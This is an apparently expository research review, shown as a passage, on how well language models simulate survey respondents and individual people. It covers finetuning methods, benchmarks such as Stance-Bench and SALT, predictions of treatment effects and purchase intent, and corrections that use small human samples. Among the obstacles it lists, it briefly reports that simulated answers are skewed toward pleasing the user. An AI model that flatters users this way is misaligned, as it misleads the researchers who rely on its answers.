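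$$W^{(p)} = W + k\,U\left(D + C^{(p)}\right)V^{\top} + a^{(p)}\,{b^{(p)}}^{\top}$$

Here $W$ is the original matrix, $D$ holds the strength of each shared direction and $k$ sets the overall scale. Only the matrix $C^{(p)}$ and the vectors $a^{(p)}$ and $b^{(p)}$ differ between people. In a typical setting, $C^{(p)}$ has 4,096 numbers, compared with 524,288 for a full separate adjustment. Keeping $C^{(p)}$ small makes it harder for the model to memorise a person's few answers. Training takes a minute or two per person.

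Li and colleagues report that this is about as accurate as, or more accurate than, an earlier method that trains a full adjustment for each person. Both methods are personalised, so the comparison doesn't show whether either one beats the item mean. A researcher could also put the same 20 to 40 answers in a prompt, so training on them adds no information about the person that a prompt couldn't, though it may help the model use the information it has.

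### New people in new studies

*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of training across studies. The researchers built a dataset, SocSci210, from 2.9 million answers by 400,491 people, and used it to train models they called Socrates. Each persona lists only a person's demographic traits, and the model predicts how that person responded to one version of an experiment.

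They trained the models in two main ways. Supervised training raises the probability of the answer that the person gave. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers. Suppose a 20-year-old man answered 6 to a question and a 31-year-old woman answered 4. The model learns to favour 6 over 4 when it reads the man's persona, by minimising

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{F'(6)}{F(6)} - \beta \ln\frac{F'(4)}{F(4)}\right)$$

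where $F$ and $F'$ are the probabilities before and after training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls the strength of the effect.

Kolluri and colleagues report that, in new studies, their strongest model's answer distributions were 26% closer to people's than those of the Qwen2.5 model they started from, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's. The gains were larger when training included part of the same study. For example, training on some of an experiment's conditions improved predictions for its other conditions by 71%.

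Ahn and colleagues measured how well the released models distinguished individuals, using de-meaned R².

| Model | 170 training studies | 40 held-out studies |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Preference optimisation | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, no survey training | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Both trained models did much better than GPT-4o-mini on the studies they had trained on. On new studies, one did about as well as GPT-4o-mini and the other did worse. Some of the 7.57% may come from memorised answers, since the model trained on those studies. Kolluri and colleagues trained a different model from GPT-4o-mini, so the last row is only a rough reference for what training changed.

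Demographics may reveal too little about a person for any method to score well, so the training may not be the problem. A fairer test would train a model on hundreds of studies with long records of each person, then evaluate it on people and studies excluded from training.

### What the training rewards

The way researchers define success during training can also be counterproductive. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Stance-Bench, a set of 2,499 tasks built from the comments of 500 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In each task, a model reads a user's past comments and a new discussion, then predicts which of about six positions the user took. GPT-5.5 defined the positions and labelled the real comments.

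The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce users' real comments along with their positions. Its average loss per token on validation data fell from 4.35 to 2.51 after one pass through the training data. But its accuracy on the test tasks was 19.50%, compared with 27.78% without this training. Uniform guessing would get about 17%.

The loss could fall so far because it is averaged over every token. If a comment takes 98 tokens and the position takes two, the position is only 2% of the tokens. A model can lower its loss a lot by learning how Hacker News users write, even if it gets worse at predicting what they think. Some of the lost accuracy came from the model choosing "other" or reaching the length limit before it named a position.

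Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by rewarding only the position. The model attempted each task eight times, and training made the attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Validation accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first half of training, but only to 25.4% by the end. On the test tasks, the trained model scored 27.78%. The untrained model scored 26.89% or 27.78%, depending on how the researchers sampled its answers, so the training may not have helped.

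The model learns little from this kind of training when all eight attempts get the same reward. If a model were right 25% of the time, independently on every attempt, about 10% of groups would be entirely wrong (0.75⁸) and almost none entirely right, so around 90% would have mixed rewards to learn from. The actual share was 44.0% early in training and 40.3% at the end. The model mostly repeated the same prediction for a given user, so it rarely produced a better one for training to reinforce.

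### One answer or a distribution?

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the entropy-based measure of subjectivity, argue that the mistake is training on single answers. Someone who would say yes 60% of the time gives only one answer in a dataset, and a flexible enough model will learn to predict that answer with certainty. Their alternative, SALT, finds people with similar personas who answered the same question, then trains the model on the share of them who chose each option. It uses a larger group when the model's predictions are more spread out.

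The argument is right about unique personas but doesn't apply when many people share one. If $n$ people have the same persona and $n_k$ of them choose option $k$, the log loss on their separate answers is

$$-\sum_k n_k \ln q_k = -n\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\ln q_k$$

The right-hand side is $n$ times the loss for training on the group's distribution. The two methods therefore have the same target, and the loss is lowest when each $q_k$ equals $n_k/n$. If the training data include a thousand people described only as Democrats, ordinary training already teaches the model how Democrats' answers are distributed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a proof that repeated answers from the same context would have this effect.

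Pooling should therefore help most when personas are detailed and data is limited. The researchers' own test met both conditions, with 193 people who had 30-trait personas and answered 100 questions. Each person divided a set of balls among the options to show how likely they were to choose each one. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the answers of about 85% of the people and compared its predictions for the others with those people's answers.

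| What the model trained on | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| No survey training | 4.280 |
| Each person's single answer | 1.287 |
| Shares among everyone who answered the question | 0.388 |
| Shares among people with similar personas (SALT) | 0.288 |

Lower divergence is better. A model scores about 1.2 if it gives 99% probability to a yes that should get 60%, so training on single answers seems to have made the model far too confident. Pooling everyone's answers to a question accounted for 90% of SALT's improvement over training on single answers, and finding similar people accounted for the other 10%. Pooling gives every person the same target, so most of the improvement didn't come from learning how people differ.

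Each training label was also the option to which a person gave the most balls, whereas the single answers in the argument are random draws. Suppose 100 similar people all lean 60–40 towards yes. Every label is then yes, and pooling them teaches the model to predict 100% yes. If instead 60 people are certain of yes and 40 are certain of no, pooling gives 60–40, even though nobody is undecided. From these labels, SALT can learn how people who are similar disagree, but not how unsure each of them is. The test also covers only new people on known questions, so it doesn't show whether the method would help with a new survey.

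### Thinking for longer

A model can often do better on a maths problem by making several attempts and taking the most common answer, because wrong answers tend to vary while correct ones agree. When it predicts a person's opinion, however, the attempts can all agree on what a typical person would say, even when that person would not. If the model gives the wrong position a 50% probability and the right one 30%, adding more votes only makes it more likely to choose the wrong one.

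This is roughly what happened on Stance-Bench. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash produce four candidate answers in different ways and then choose among them.

| Method | Right position among the candidates | Chosen when present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | | | 27.5% |
| Four separate attempts, choosing the one that best reflects their agreement | 33.8% | 81% | 27.3% |
| Four deliberately different answers, choosing the one rated most likely | 73.2% | 34.8% | 25.5% |

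Separate attempts were too similar. A related method that also used four attempts produced only 1.29 different positions on average. Asking the model for different answers put the right position on the list more than twice as often, but the model then chose it only slightly more often than the 25% expected from picking one of the four at random.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have done slightly better in some tests. *Synthetic Personalities* compared three open models with and without a thinking mode on the German panel. Accuracy changed by at most two points. The correlation across people rose by 0.073 for Qwen 3 and 0.036 for Gemma 4, with no detectable change for Ministral 3. Most of the questions in the comparison were about people's circumstances, not their opinions.

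Reasoning has helped less on the 19 new twin studies. Ahn and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 to reason step by step did not raise its de-meaned R² above 4.44%. Four newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored lower, between 2.19% and 3.44%.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which simulates experiments on business decisions, warns that explicit reasoning may push a model towards an ideal decision rule that people don't follow. A model may also attribute the wrong reasons to people. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) tested whether people's stated reasons helped to predict their reactions to product ideas. The reasons people actually gave worked best, while reasons that a language model made up for them often made the predictions worse. The model tended to repeat a product's selling points even for people who had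 rejected them, such as one person who doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect well enough.

Reasoning is more promising when it makes the model check what the person has actually said. For each of a user's past comments, Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B which position in the new discussion the comment supported, and whether it was relevant at all. If comment $i$ gives position $j$ a probability $p_i(j)$ and has a relevance weight $\bar{w}_i$, with the weights adding up to one, then

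$$S_j = \sum_i \bar{w}_i \ln p_i(j), \qquad P(j) \propto e^{aB_j + bS_j}$$

where $B_j$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives position $j$ when it predicts directly. The researchers fitted only $a$ and $b$ to real answers.

Suppose the model initially favours position A over B by 60% to 40%. A comment with a weight of 0.9 supports B by 80% to 20%, and one with a weight of 0.1 supports A by 60% to 40%. With $a = b = 1$, the combined prediction favours B by 69% to 31%.

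This method got 28.04% of the test tasks right, compared with 25.48% using the direct scores alone. When the researchers replaced the user's comments with someone else's, accuracy fell to 25.65%, which suggests that the user's own history mattered. But their main statistical tests used a score that gives every position equal weight, and neither difference remained significant after they corrected for making two comparisons. Using the user's most recent comments worked about as well as searching for the most relevant ones.

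## Which uses of simulated respondents survive these limits?

A simulated respondent that barely distinguishes one person from another can still be useful, because many uses don't require predicting individual preferences. A company choosing between two slogans only needs to know which one people like better on average, but an assistant that orders someone's dinner has to predict that person's taste. The table sorts common uses by what the simulation has to get right.

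| Use | What has to be right | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among slogans, draft questions or treatments | The order of the averages | Correlation with human averages across the options |
| Estimating support for a policy | The average itself | Error against a human sample, in points |
| Describing a population and its subgroups | The spread, and each group's average | Distance between distributions, group by group |
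| Sorting customers into types, or explaining who holds a view | How answers relate to each other and to people's traits | The same correlations or regressions in human data |
| Filling in missing answers, digital twins, agents that choose for someone | Each person's departure from the average | Correlation across people within an item |

Most of the empirical papers that Ahn and colleagues reviewed tested only averages, which is enough for the first two rows but not for the others.

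### Predicting which message works

The best evidence for simulating averages comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly show people different messages and measure the treatment effect, which is the difference between the groups' average answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 answer as a representative range of Americans and used its answers to predict 476 effects from 70 preregistered experiments with 105,165 participants. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, and the predictions were at least as accurate as human forecasters'.

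Two kinds of error largely cancel out in this calculation. People's individual quirks mostly average out within each condition, so the model doesn't have to predict them. If the simulated average is too high by $b_1$ in one condition and $b_0$ in the other, the predicted effect is off by only $b_1 - b_0$, so a model that rates everything eight points too high can still predict the effect exactly.

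The errors don't cancel if the model overreacts to the message itself, as GPT-4 seems to have done. Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology, commenting on the version of the study since published in *Nature*, notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation doesn't rule out this error. GPT-4 was therefore good at predicting which message would work better, but its estimates were a poor basis for deciding whether the difference would be worth paying for.

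The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that had not appeared publicly when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised results can't explain it. It was lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once, but GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled expert forecasts. Combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone. The same ability could help someone choose the most effective harmful message. The researchers tested this risk with social media posts that might make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine.

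Predicting an experiment's results may not require simulating people. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

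Results have been worse in a broader set of experiments. Hullman and colleagues describe a test by Cui and co-authors on 156 psychology and management studies, in which simulated and human effect sizes correlated at only about 0.5. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

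Those two rates would make statistical significance useless for screening ideas. If a team tested 100 ideas on simulated respondents and 20 of them really worked, the simulation would flag about 16 of the 20 good ideas and 66 of the 80 bad ones. Only a fifth of the flagged ideas would work, no better than picking at random. This calculation is rough because the two maximum rates may come from different models and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. But large simulated samples make the problem hard to avoid. With 10,000 simulated answers per condition and a standard deviation of 20 points, a bias of one point is enough to make a useless idea look highly significant. Ranking ideas by predicted effect is safer than keeping every idea that passes a significance test.

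### Ranking products

Companies mostly want to know which products people would buy. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, report that simulated consumers reach 90% of human test–retest reliability. The researchers work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy, and Colgate-Palmolive, a maker of personal care products. They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. Each survey covered one product.

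When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a number, it nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. So they had the model write a short reply instead, such as "I'd probably buy it", and measured how similar the reply was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. If $\gamma_r$ is the similarity to statement $r$, the probability of rating $r$ is essentially

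$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_s\left(\gamma_s - \gamma_{\min}\right)}$$

For example, similarities of 0.60, 0.62, 0.66, 0.72 and 0.70 become probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33%. This brought the simulated distributions much closer to the human ones.

Maier and colleagues calculated the 90% figure by correlating the simulated and human averages across the 57 products, then dividing the result by the correlation between the averages from two random halves of the human sample. The figure measures how well the simulation ranks products relative to how well one group of people predicts another, not the share of people whose answers the model got right.

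A perfect model could exceed the correlation between the two halves, which Maier and colleagues treat as the maximum attainable. Both halves contain sampling noise, but a perfect model would predict each product's true average. If the two halves correlated at 0.64, the perfect model would correlate with either half at √0.64, or 0.80, and score 125%. A model that scored 90% would have a correlation of 0.58, which is 72% of the attainable 0.80.

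The ranking is still impressive, since a standard machine-learning method, trained on half the surveys using demographics and broad product features, reached only 65%. But the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so they don't know how well their method would work on others. They also suspect that it succeeds partly because people discuss this kind of product so much online.

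When the personas left out demographics, Gemini 2.0 Flash's distributions matched the human ones very closely, slightly better than with demographics included. But the results were much less useful, because the ranking score fell from 92% to 50%. The products' average ratings were all close to 4, so a model could reproduce the usual pattern of 4s and 5s without knowing which products people preferred.

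Repeating a simulation doesn't show whether it is right. Steffen Jahn and three colleagues ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three successive weeks, with new human samples and 21 sets of simulated answers from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on their research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), summarises the results. When a single prompt generated all the simulated people, average consistency across the three weeks was 0.59. Creating a diverse set of personas first and then expanding it raised this to 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 for people. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly every version. A company that ran the better method twice could easily mistake the similar results for accuracy.

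### Subgroups and relationships between answers

Simulated totals can be roughly right even when the figures for subgroups are wrong. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found in an early test that simulated percentages came within four points of the real ones on frequently asked political questions. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff (2026) say that the subgroup figures behind those totals contained many errors, and that simulated samples also fail to reproduce human response patterns on non-political questions. Verasight's business gives it an interest in that conclusion, but Smith reports that simulated respondents also exaggerated differences between groups in the test by Pew, which doesn't sell surveys.

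Errors that cancel in the total can badly distort a comparison. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more one party's supporters donate than the other's. Write $Z$ for party (0 or 1) and $\varepsilon$ for the model's error on each person. If the true difference is $\beta$, a regression on the simulated answers gives

$$\tilde{\beta} = \beta + \frac{\text{Cov}(Z, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(Z)}$$

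If the parties are the same size and the model predicts $3 too much for one and $3 too little for the other, the overall average is right but the difference is off by $6. High accuracy doesn't prevent this kind of error. Hullman and colleagues cite an example in which predicted labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting estimate had a bias of roughly 30% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

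Using simulated respondents to sort customers into types is risky. Barrie and Cerina tested 28 models and found that a single underlying dimension explained more of the variation in simulated attitudes than in real people's attitudes. A marketing team using such data would probably find neater customer types than really exist.

### Acting for one person

Predictions about individuals are the hardest use to defend, because their errors don't average out. If Anna's digital twin gives an answer that is too high, the prediction for Anna is still wrong even if Ben's twin gives one that is too low.

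Filling in missing survey answers is the most feasible of these uses, but when other people have answered the question, simpler statistical methods do almost as well as a language model.

An agent that makes choices for someone faces a similar problem. If one dish is much more popular than another, the agent can order the popular one without knowing anything about the customer. If the two are equally popular, it has to rely on what it knows about the customer, and an agent no better than the twins in the 19 new studies would do only slightly better than chance. Asking the customer is much more reliable. In the Twin-2K-500 retest, people's earlier answers predicted their later ones far better than the twins did.

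### Adding a small human sample

A researcher who needs an accurate average can correct the simulation with a few real answers. Suppose 10,000 simulated people rate a policy 62 out of 100 on average. The researcher surveys 100 real people, whose average is 55, and has the model predict the same 100 people's answers, which gives an average of 60. The model was 5 points too high for them, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 5 = 57. With $n$ real people, $N$ simulated people and predictions $f$, the estimate is

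$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f(X_i)\right)$$

where $Y_i$ is a real person's answer, $X_i$ is that person's persona and $\tilde{X}_j$ is the persona of a simulated person. The correction removes the model's bias on average, as long as both sets of personas represent the same population and the model didn't train on these people's answers.

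The correction also removes any information the model provides about the average. If the model predicts 62 for everyone, its mean error on the 100 real people is −7 and the corrected estimate is 55, the human average. The result would be the same if it predicted 40 or the true average for everyone. In the first example, the model moved the estimate from 55 to 57 only because it predicted lower ratings for the 100 real people than for the population. The correction therefore benefits only from the model's ability to predict how people differ, which is what these models do worst.

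To see how much a weak model can help, give its adjustment a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_n - \bar{f}_N\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the human average, and $\bar{f}_n$ and $\bar{f}_N$ are the model's average predictions for the real and simulated people. A weight of 1 gives the previous formula. If $N$ is very large, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2 - 2\lambda\rho\sigma\sigma_f + \lambda^2\sigma_f^2\right)$$

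where $\sigma$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of people's answers and the predictions, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The best weight is $\rho\sigma/\sigma_f$, which reduces the variance to

$$\frac{\sigma^2\left(1 - \rho^2\right)}{n}$$

so $n$ human answers become as informative as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ answers would be without the model.

| Predictor, with approximate figures from Twin-2K-500 | ρ² | What 100 human answers are worth |
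|---|---|---|
| Digital twins | 5% | 105 |
| Regression on the same records | 15% | 118 |
| Perfect knowledge of people's stable views | 61% | 256 |

Adding a twin's predictions to 100 human answers improves the estimate about as much as surveying five more people, no matter how many answers the researcher simulates. Giving the predictions the wrong weight can make the estimate worse. In the 19 new studies, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.2 with the human answers and 0.63 times their spread. With a weight of 1, predictions like these would make 100 human answers only as informative as about 87 human answers alone.

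The gains in practice have been similarly small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The predictions were worth at most 1,275 extra human decisions. In another study, on two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%. According to the formula, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of about 0.35. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when methods of this kind make experiments more precise, and provides software for dividing a budget between human answers and predictions.

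To use a model's estimates of averages, researchers have to assume that it will be about as accurate on a new question as on earlier ones. The twins' averages in the 19 new studies were about as accurate as averages from ten real people. If that held for a new question, and the model was as likely to be too high as too low, its average would add roughly as much information as ten extra respondents. That is little help to a survey of 1,000, but for a team with 500 draft slogans and no budget to test them, the simulation could replace about 5,000 interviews. Ten people per slogan are too few to distinguish slogans that differ by a point or two, but they can help eliminate the bad ones. Bafna and colleagues had a similar use in mind for draft survey questions.

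### Can a simulation replace a study?

In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend using simulations for now in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They eventually want simulated data that researchers can use as if it came from people. They identify five obstacles: simulated answers lack diversity, misrepresent some groups, are skewed toward pleasing the user, come from processes unlike human thought, and may not carry over to new situations. They consider all five tractable, partly because most studies have tried only a few of the available remedies. One remedy is to have the model predict answers as an expert would, instead of playing the respondent.

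In July 2025, Anthis thought another year of work could bring substantial improvements (Stanford University, 2025). Published results on treatment effects have since strengthened the case for using models to predict averages. There is much less evidence of progress in predicting individuals, and the newer models that Ahn and colleagues tested did no better than GPT-4.1.

Hullman and colleagues also accept exploratory uses, but they reject replacing people in a new study just because a model matched human results in earlier ones. They argue that a simulation can safely replace people only under two conditions. First, the model must not have trained on the kind of material under study, because success on familiar studies is weak evidence of success on new ones. Second, the model's errors must not change the estimate the researcher wants, and even a very accurate model may fail this condition.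 Checking the second condition requires human answers to the new study, and a researcher who has enough of those may not need the simulation.

This is a convincing objection to using simulations as the final test of a hypothesis. It matters less for a company choosing which three of 50 packages to test on real customers, because that test will reveal many of the simulation's mistakes. Hullman and colleagues warn that even here a slight bias can produce many false leads, because most effects in social science are small. In one set of simulated bargaining and auction scenarios, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

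Past accuracy is more useful when the outcome eventually becomes known. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht, 2026) distinguishes polls that forecast something from polls that measure something. An election forecast can be made without interviewing voters, and once the ballots are counted, anyone can check whether the method works. No ballot count shows how many people would support a candidate today, so the only way to check a simulated answer is to ask people.

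Researchers who use simulations to choose what to study could build a similar record. Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs report how they used the simulation alongside the human results that followed. Over time, these reports would show how far to trust simulated rankings in each field. Labs would also have to test a few of the rejected ideas on people to learn whether rejecting them was a mistake.
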